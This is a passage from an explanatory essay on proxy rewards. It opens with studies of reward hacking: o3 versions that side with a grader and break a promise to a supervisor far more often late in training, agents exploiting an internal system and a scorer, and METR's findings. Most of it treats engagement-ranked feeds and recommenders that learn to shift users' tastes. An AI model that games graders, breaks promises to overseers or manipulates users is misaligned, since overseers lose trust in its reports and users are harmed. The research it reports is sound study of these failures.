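The method has to set the grader's preferences against someone else's, because a model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style might adopt it on the assumption that users liked it too. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to please.

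The method was then applied to versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often across 14 coding evaluations. In a separate test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
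|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. A fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what can't explain this, because the late version mostly kept its promise when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

Another possible explanation is that the late version had absorbed the documents better. If so, it should also have responded more strongly in the coding tests when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. The gap in those tests changed comparatively little over training. The researchers acknowledge that other differences between the sets of documents could still have biased the results. Their findings apply only to the tasks they tested and to versions of o3 that OpenAI never released.

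Other evidence fits better with cheating being a habit learned in training. On one of METR's programming tasks, models often assumed that their files contained the answers and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a behavior learned in training. METR also points out that its evaluations give the model no reward, so any cheating in them must carry over from training. A habit would also explain why o3 kept planning to hack when told not to, although a model that expected the grader to ignore the instruction would do the same.

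The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents reasoned at length about what the scorer would accept, which suggests that they were pursuing a passing score. But some ran experiments that helped the group while putting their own tasks at risk, which is odd for an agent pursuing only its own reward. However, some of these agents already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they may have had little to lose.

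Training had probably encouraged this behaviour. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months before the attack. They first used it to pass messages and later had administrator control of it. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in early July, fixed the weaknesses and carried on training. Rogero argues that training had by then reinforced the models' tendency to search for exploits together. Neither explanation requires the agents to have been hostile towards Hugging Face.

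The two explanations may describe stages of the same process. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tasks. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A similar model based on Kimi K2.5, which had learned hacking less thoroughly, changed far less. A model trained on badly built tasks may therefore learn specific tricks at first and, with enough training, develop a more general interest in satisfying the grader. The evidence for that general interest is strongest in coding, where models get much of their reinforcement learning.

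Outside researchers rarely get the access they would need to determine why a model cheated in a particular incident. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and to run ablation tests, which remove part of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. If a model retrained without the exploitable tasks stopped cheating, that would show that the behaviour came from those tasks. To tell whether the original model was cheating out of habit or pursuing reward, researchers would also have to give it an unfamiliar grader and see whether it looked for new ways to satisfy that grader.

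## Engagement as a measure of what users value

A coding task usually has an intended solution, so people can check whether a model cheated. They cannot check in the same way whether a social media post was worth a user's time, so platforms rank posts largely by engagement, meaning clicks, replies, viewing time and other behaviour they can record. Engagement is then a proxy reward for the true objective, which is what users value.

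### How a feed is ranked

A ranking system starts with a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model predicts how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

Twitter, now X, published a set of weights in April 2023. They are out of date but make a good example. The table applies six of them, as listed by the software vendor PostEverywhere, to a friend's holiday photo and a provocative political post, using invented probabilities.

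| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Political post: probability | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.04% | 0.030 | 0.3% | 0.225 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
| Report | −369 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
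| Total | | | 0.144 | | 0.391 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the political post scores far higher because it is more likely to start an argument. The negative weights help somewhat, since the political post would fall below the photo if its chance of negative feedback were a little over 0.6% instead of 0.3%. But these weights only count annoyance that users are likely to register by pressing a button, and a user who types an angry reply instead of pressing it raises the score.

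JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's formula applies its weights to the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not to the number of likes or reports the post has received. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to have any effect. After X published new weights in 2026, with −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, a mistaken claim spread that one report cancels out 468 likes.

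Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X never did, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. The company released a new version in January 2026. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) objected that the new version didn't give them the transparency they needed to understand how X works. X added the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), published on a Russian security news site.

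JOPR, which draws on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about 60 predictions for each post. The weight is still 0.5 for a like, but it is now 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. If the user and the author follow each other, the weight for replying to an original post rises to 20. A 3% chance of a reply therefore adds 0.15 points to most posts and 0.6 to an original post by a mutual follower. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. X then adjusts the total, for instance by multiplying the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and lowering the score of each further post by the same author.

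X kept some of its systems private, including those that use its Grok language model to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports the company's explanation that spammers could use the details to evade these systems. Such evasion is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. People can exploit the published weights in a similar way, since an author who knows that replies count ten times as much as likes has a reason to write posts that provoke replies.

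Even complete code would leave out much of what determines how the algorithm behaves. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. The weights show that X values replies, but the model learns from users' past behaviour which posts will get them.

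### Replacing one measure with another

Platforms have changed their measures when the old ones failed. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for longer over those that only got clicks, because a misleading title could attract clicks from people who left within seconds. Watch time dealt with that problem, but it can be just as high for a video that someone regrets watching as for one they enjoyed.

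Facebook announced in 2018 that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and conversations between friends, over passive viewing. The company's own researchers warned that the change rewarded angry posts, according to internal documents that became public in 2021. Facebook had also been counting an emoji reaction as five likes, and it eventually cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero.

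Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep updating the proxy assumes that designers know which neglected feature matters most at the time. A platform that observes only behaviour may not learn which feature that is until users complain or leave.

### A user with two sets of preferences

Platforms may cause these failures by putting profit ahead of their users, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that engagement can mislead even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host might reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest might have been hoping that someone would take it away.

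Kleinberg and colleagues' model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, which the researchers call the content's "moreishness". If system 1 wants another, the user continues automatically. System 2 can decide whether to leave only when system 1 loses interest.

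System 2 gets an average value of v from each item for as long as it stays interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Every item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, which is worth W. A session then has two parts. The first lasts an average of 1/(1 − q) items, each with a net benefit of v − W. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs W and brings nothing. This gives

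average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and it does so only if the average benefit is positive.

For example, suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so system 2 wants ten items on average. The third column of the table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else. In the last column, moreish content is also somewhat more enjoyable, so v is 1.5 + 0.4p.

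| Moreishness (p) | Items per session, if the user visits | Benefit, value fixed | Benefit, value rising with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 19 | User stays away | User stays away |

With value fixed, every increase in session length makes the user worse off. Engagement climbs from 10 items to 15, then drops to zero when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the content with the highest engagement always gives the user zero benefit. They suggest that this could explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts.

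Better content can produce the same session lengths. If p stays at 0 and system 2 remains interested for longer, so that sessions average 14 items, the user's benefit rises from 5 to 7. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish this case from the one in the table where sessions also average 14 items but the benefit is 1.

The third column is a causal failure by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions. Longer sessions are a sign of benefit when better content causes them, but here the platform has lengthened them in another way. The last column looks more like an extremal failure, because engagement and benefit rise together only up to 11 items, where benefit peaks. Engagement can be pushed to about 18.6 items, but by then the benefit has fallen back to zero.

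Engagement can mislead even without impulses. Suppose p is 0, and the platform switches to content that holds system 2's interest for 20 items instead of 10 but is worth only 1.2 per item instead of 1.5. Sessions double in length, but the benefit falls from 5 to 4.

The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that items are independent and that users correctly estimate how much benefit a visit will bring. It also leaves out addiction in the strict sense, where past use changes how much someone enjoys or needs further use. Kleinberg and colleagues tried a version in which system 2's interest fades steadily instead of ending at random, and users behaved in much the same way.

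They don't conclude that platforms should remove everything that appeals to impulse. In the last column, some moreishness makes the user better off. The effects of features such as autoplay also depend on the content, just as automatically refilling a bowl of salad is less of a problem than refilling a bowl of chips.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The model shows that engagement can diverge from what users value, but not whether it does on a real platform. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. At the same time, the researchers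 collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

Participants then answered questions about the tweets from both sets, mixed together in random order. They judged the author's emotions and described their own. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about that side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like that one on Twitter.

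The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations of the answers for the chronological timeline.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
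| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The researchers had predicted that the engagement timeline would leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its ranking partly on whether users came back. Instead, readers felt more of every emotion in the survey. Overall, the engagement ranking matched what people said they wanted slightly better than the chronological one did, but it matched worse for political tweets.

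The result for political tweets is hard to explain as regressional error, which weakens the benefit of selection but doesn't reverse it. More likely, the error depends on the value, because some of the tweets people least want to see are also the hardest to ignore. Error of that kind can make selection harmful, as the earlier mathematics showed.

Comparing the two timelines accounts for whom each person chose to follow, which earlier studies of emotional posts often did not do. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the engagement timeline could also include strangers' posts, which may explain some of the difference. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating 20 tweets one by one is quite unlike scrolling past them. The results were similar when the researchers used GPT-4 instead of participants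 to judge the tweets' content, so the findings about content don't seem to depend on how participants read other people's emotions.

A later audit of X used a broader measure of what people want. A Stanford-led team surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's answers with the posts in their "Following" and "For You" feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be promoted into the For You feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with content they disagree with, especially by replying, which X's algorithm treats as a reason to show them more of it.

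The same study found that X showed more of these provocative posts to people who identified as Democrats, though 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) says the exact reason is unclear. A mismatch with someone's values isn't always a failure, because people may want to know what their opponents are saying, and a general survey of values doesn't measure that. The audit by Milli and colleagues is stronger evidence on this point because participants judged the actual tweets.

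### Whether the effects last

Neither audit changed users' feeds over a long period, so neither shows that engagement ranking makes people more hostile in the long run. Milli and colleagues cite large experiments from 2023 in which researchers altered people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how much people disliked the opposing political side between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. In a related experiment, reshared posts brought people more political news but had no detectable effect on their beliefs.

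These results are compatible with the Twitter audit. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each tweet, and a small change of mood may fade by the next day. The platforms also differed. But the null results are evidence against the simple view that seeing angrier posts makes people steadily angrier.

Studies that change the feeds of a limited number of users leave open a slower effect through the people who write the posts, because such changes hardly alter what authors find worthwhile to publish. If ranking rewards hostility for years, authors may learn to produce more of it, and even a chronological feed will then contain more hostile posts. An audit that uses the chronological feed as its baseline would understate this effect. Recommendations also influence which accounts people follow, and this changes the baseline further.

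### What engagement still tells a platform

Engagement is useful as a measure because every visit produces a lot of it at no extra effort to the user, whereas platforms rarely see what people say they want. It also contains information about what users value. In the Twitter audit, people liked the tweets in the engagement timeline slightly more overall, and Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking led people to spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did.

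People can also deliberately choose content that critics think the algorithm led them to. Studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were looking for them. Many observers had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations drew people step by step towards extreme political videos.

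Return visits are probably a better measure of what users value than session length. In the model from Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse can prolong a session, but the considered self decides whether to start one. Return visits are still a limited measure, because the user in the table keeps visiting whether the benefit is 5 or 1. A platform with many different users would notice a decline sooner, but only by losing those who benefited least.

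### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preferences might look like. They took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the engagement timeline.

However, nearly all the reduction in partisan content came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side than under the engagement ranking, but about as much towards the other. Their feelings about their opponents were not significantly different. People's considered preferences may therefore include some of the bias that critics blame on impulse.

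Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the first version broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't show readers more of their own side. This ranking reflects the designer's judgement that hostility is bad as well as what users want. Other researchers have proposed building such judgements into rankings openly, for instance by favouring posts that express support for democracy.

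The Stanford researchers built a browser extension that reorders a feed according to the values the user selects. One of them, Ziv Epstein, warns that the extension could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes.

Asking users about every post isn't practical, so surveys would have to guide the use of engagement signals instead of replacing them. X's code reserves a place in the feed for an occasional survey. Milli and some of her colleagues had earlier developed a method that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with stated preferences and helps predict them. Another method uses the timing of people's return visits to estimate whether recommendations served their longer-term interests. With either method, the platform is still optimising a prediction, and a model trained on a small number of survey answers could have its own errors for the ranking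 to exploit.

The main risk of such a change is that people would spend less time on the platform. The audit also can't show whether they would, or whether they would be more likely to return. Milli and colleagues built their alternative feed from tweets that participants had already rated, and nobody used it from day to day.

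## How a recommender can raise engagement by changing its users

X's formula scores each post by what the user is likely to do on seeing it. A platform can instead use reinforcement learning to train its ranker on engagement over a longer period, including clicks on future visits. Those clicks depend on the user's tastes at the time, which depend partly on what the ranker has shown them by then. If some tastes are easier to serve than others, the ranker can increase total engagement by moving users towards those tastes, which is called user tampering.

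### A two-evening example

Suppose a ranker recommends one video on each of two evenings. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 30% chance of clicking on an angry political one. Cooking videos don't change these tastes. But seeing a political video on the first evening raises the chance of clicking on another to 80% and lowers the chance for a cooking video to 40%.

| Plan | Expected clicks, evening 1 | Expected clicks, evening 2 | Total | Total if tastes had not changed |
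|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cooking, politics | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Politics, cooking | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Politics, politics | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

A ranker that maximises the next click shows cooking on both evenings and does not change the user's taste. A ranker that maximises total clicks over the two evenings shows politics both times, because it loses 0.2 clicks on the first evening but gains 0.3 on the second. With a discount factor γ, politics gives the higher two-evening total only if γ is above 2/3. Over 30 evenings without discounting, politics brings 23.5 clicks and cooking brings 15.

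Judged by the user's original tastes, the plan with the most clicks is the worst of the four. The platform can't tell this from its records, because the click rate could also rise from 30% to 80% if the ranker discovered something the user already liked.

### User tampering in a simulated news feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse the problem using causal influence diagrams, which Everitt and colleagues had used for reward tampering. In the simplest diagram, the state is a record of recent clicks, the action is a recommendation and the reward comes from new clicks. They argue that this diagram leaves out the user's opinions, which the system never observes. For example, suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked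 because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

When the diagram includes opinions, a path runs from a recommendation to the user's later opinions, and then to later clicks and reward. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its reward through this path. A system "exploits" user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

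Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an agent would do this by simulating a feed that recommends 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They created five users, including a "strong left" user with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on others. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side is multiplied by a factor that averages more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more partisan.

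Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong-left user one right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately but raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 40% to 44%. This tampering increases total expected clicks if at least eight articles remain. Seven right-wing articles are enough to reach the limit, and following them with 23 left-wing articles brings the total to about 18 expected clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing articles.

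The researchers trained an agent with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. With left-wing users, the agent spent most of the first quarter of the run on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the users' leaning. It then recommended mainly right-wing articles for about another quarter, and left-wing ones for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whose tastes it couldn't change, it recommended what the user liked. The same phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

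The researchers chose this form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The result therefore shows that a standard algorithm can find a tampering strategy without an explicit model of opinions, but the incentive to tamper came from the rule they had written for the users. They also found that a crude policy, which picked sources at random for ten articles and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned about as much reward. This worried them because the agent kept settling on tampering when a less manipulative policy would have done nearly as well. However, about a third of the crude policy's random articles also came from the opposing side, so it polarised users to some extent too.

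A platform could also do this on purpose. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained agents in a similar simulation with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr doesn't claim that this is happening or possible with current systems.

### Why the remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Reward tampering leaves the correct reward settings unchanged, so a better-informed agent could discover them. When a feed's recommender changes a user's opinions, the reward function still counts clicks accurately, but even a better-informed agent could not discover the old opinions because the user no longer holds them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this a form of "transition tampering" because it changes how the environment responds to recommendations.

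They argue that three of the designs from Everitt and colleagues fail for recommenders: direct learning, the counterfactual agent and the agent that plans for changes to its reward function. All three require that the hidden settings carry no information about the next state. But the state of a feed is a record of clicks, which depend on the user's opinions, and without that record the system would have nothing to learn from.

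The agent that ignores future changes is easier to adapt. The designer would model the user's tastes at the start and reward the agent for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the agent actually gets. In the two-evening example, that would give cooking 1.0 and politics 0.6. But if the user later became interested in politics independently, the feed would keep recommending content based on their old tastes. Fixing this requires a way to distinguish changes the recommender causes from those that would have happened anyway.

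### Estimating how tastes would have changed

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting these changes before a platform deploys a new recommender. A neural network estimates each user's next preferences from records of which items the user saw and which they chose. Nobody can observe the preferences directly, so training adjusts the network until its estimates predict the recorded choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.

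In a test of a new recommender, the network estimates a user's preferences, the recommender picks a list of items, and the simulation draws the user's choice and adds it to the history. Repeating these steps forecasts how the user's preferences would change.

The designer then compares the forecast with "safe shifts", changes that seem unlikely to be a serious problem. One baseline is no change from the initial preferences. Another is the "natural" change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random. The measure is

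distance = value of the chosen items under the forecast preferences − value of the same items under the safe preferences

In the two-evening example, showing politics twice has a distance of 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 from the initial preferences. Safe shifts serve as a trust region. A recommender whose shifts stay near them is probably acceptable, and one whose shifts are far from them needs investigation. The researchers also trained recommenders to maximise engagement plus the value of the same items under each safe baseline, which penalises large shifts.

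| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender drove simulated users towards one narrow set of preferences, where their choices were easier to predict. The short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree, so a recommender can shift tastes without any reward for doing so. The penalty brought preferences much closer to the baselines. It also reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30%, a loss that the paper calls slight but few platforms would willingly accept. The penalised far-sighted recommender's engagement was only about 8% lower than that of the unpenalised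 short-sighted one.

These figures come from recommenders trained and scored with full knowledge of the simulated users. When the researchers instead scored the unpenalised far-sighted recommender with the learned model, its value under natural preferences was 2.05 rather than −1.09. The penalised recommender still scored higher, but a designer who saw only the 2.05 would have missed the problem.

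The researchers also designed the simulation so that manipulating users would raise engagement, and they warn that real users are more complicated. They use "preferences" to mean whatever guides a user's next choice, not what the user wants in the long run. The difference matters because Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking matched what people did better than what they said they wanted.

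### Why a short-sighted ranker may not stay short-sighted

A platform can train its recommender only on the next click to remove the incentive to change users, but Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the training method can bring the incentive back. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news feed judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, but also by changing its users' interests to make them more predictable or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The incentive exists whenever such a change would improve the score, but training that leaves out the later benefit can hide it from the learner.

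They built a simple test in which an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects and receives

reward = (1 if it cooperated last time) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −½. A learner trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and ordinary learners did.

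The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner was still short-sighted, but those that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefit when selection took place, so they were more likely to be kept.

The failure can also occur without selection among learners. Q-learning that gave no weight to future rewards failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate when it has just cooperated, which is also when rewards are higher, so it can overestimate the value of cooperating.

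In a simulated news feed, population-based training made click predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and made the mix of people using the service change faster. These shifts exceeded those from ordinary training only in learners with an accuracy above 60%. Some shift was inevitable because the researchers had assumed that showing an article always raised interest in its topic, but the extra shift came from the training method.

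To hide the incentive again, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

Platforms commonly choose between rankers in live tests that last weeks. Keeping the version with the most engagement could similarly select for changes in users. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this, but the possibility means that knowing a ranker's training target isn't enough to rule out an incentive to change users.

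A short horizon can also cause harm. Clickbait raises engagement now but reduces trust later, so a ranker that optimises only one step ahead will favour it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But they also prove that, in a simple class of models, a long enough horizon always makes influencing the user optimal if a permanent change in the user would allow a higher average reward than any policy could achieve without that change.

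### Which changes are legitimate

If a recommender's objective includes users' future satisfaction, its designers have to choose whether to measure that satisfaction by users' preferences before or after they change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans more than two steps ahead.

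Most people would object to this, but the reason isn't evident from the ratings alone. If the recommendations were exercise classes that Bob dreaded at first and then came to love, the ratings could be identical and many people would approve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might use and find a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main objection |
|---|---|
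| The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores everything the user objected to before changing |
| The user's at the start | Can lock the user into old preferences |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the user do better than that, and can still reward bad influence |
| The user's at each moment, with preferences required to develop as they would without the system | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
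| The user's at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| A version of the user that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose, and the system may still push the user away from that version |
| Every possible version of the user, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

A system that judges everything by the user's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he became.

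The third and fourth rows of the table are the two safe baselines from 2022, and the same objections apply to them. They are therefore more useful for flagging a recommender that needs examination than for defining what is good for users.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly how the user would judge everything in every state of mind, so better data would not remove the disagreement between the user's earlier and later selves. They conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They acknowledge that their model doesn't let people state how they want to be changed. Such statements would help in some cases, such as when someone signs up for a language course, but not in Bob's, because he hasn't asked to be changed.

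### Long-horizon training on real platforms

Several platforms have tested recommenders that optimize for "long-term" results instead of just the next click, though "long-term" can mean anything from a single session to months. *RecoMind* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with a one-step policy on a video platform with 40 million users. With reinforcement learning, users watched 8.85% more videos, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The system planned only within a session, so it was not directly rewarded for changing what a user would like next month.

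*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system designed for a longer horizon. The Chinese video company Kuaishou tested it on 20% of its short-video users in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, which the paper considers highly significant at that scale.

Pinterest has used later behaviour to train its rankers. In *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), the training data recorded whether people returned within a week to posts they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited posts rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports further Pinterest tests lasting three to four weeks. It cites increases in time spent and successful sessions as evidence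 that the quality of engagement had improved. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, time spent can rise while users become worse off.

So long-horizon training is used at large scale. These gains don't show whether it changes users' tastes, because a ranker that matches people with things they already like would also increase watching and return visits.

### Field evidence on changed opinions

The best recent evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from an experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 people took part (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Switching from the chronological to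 the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved users' opinions in a conservative direction, for instance on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because people had started following conservative activists whose posts the algorithm showed them, and kept following them afterwards. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, adds that people's party identification did not change.

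This experiment shows influence, but not user tampering. It would be user tampering only if training favoured the recommendations because the change in opinion raised later engagement. The formula that X published in 2023 adds up predicted reactions to individual posts, so the shift in opinion was more likely a side effect.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments on YouTube in which participants chose five videos from recommendations that the researchers controlled. Changing the recommendations affected what people watched and for how long, but hardly changed their political attitudes. The researchers note that their design can't detect the effects of long exposure or effects on unusually susceptible people.

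Even a lasting change in behaviour may not mean that tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment with a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what people clicked on, the recommender learned from those clicks, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Changes in the categories people saw suggest that the recommender had adapted to them, not simply that the campaign had persuaded them. Anyone looking for user tampering in click records would have to rule out such adaptation.

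### Why simulations cannot settle the question

Simulations avoid this difficulty because the researchers know every user's true preferences. But they know them only because they wrote the rules by which preferences change, and whether tampering raises engagement depends on those rules. If opposing articles had had no effect on the users that Kasirzadeh and Evans created, their agent would have had nothing to exploit. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that simulations can isolate a mechanism over long periods but rest on assumptions that may not hold for real people, while live experiments are usually short.

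Language models can simulate users without hand-written rules, but the simulated users may not behave like real ones. *SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films. They tended to rate those genres higher afterwards, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. The paper says this result needs further validation. The language model may be reproducing descriptions in its training data of how people respond to repeated exposure.

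A more direct test would randomly assign real users to rankers that differ only in their horizon, run them for several months, and then offer everyone the same list of items. Because the list would be identical, a difference in choices between the groups would reflect the users and not the feed. If users of the ranker with the longer horizon had moved further towards tastes that produce more engagement, that would be good evidence of user tampering. The test would also expose people to the harm being studied, so the researchers would need participants' informed consent and a rule for stopping early.

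## Chatbots trained on user approval

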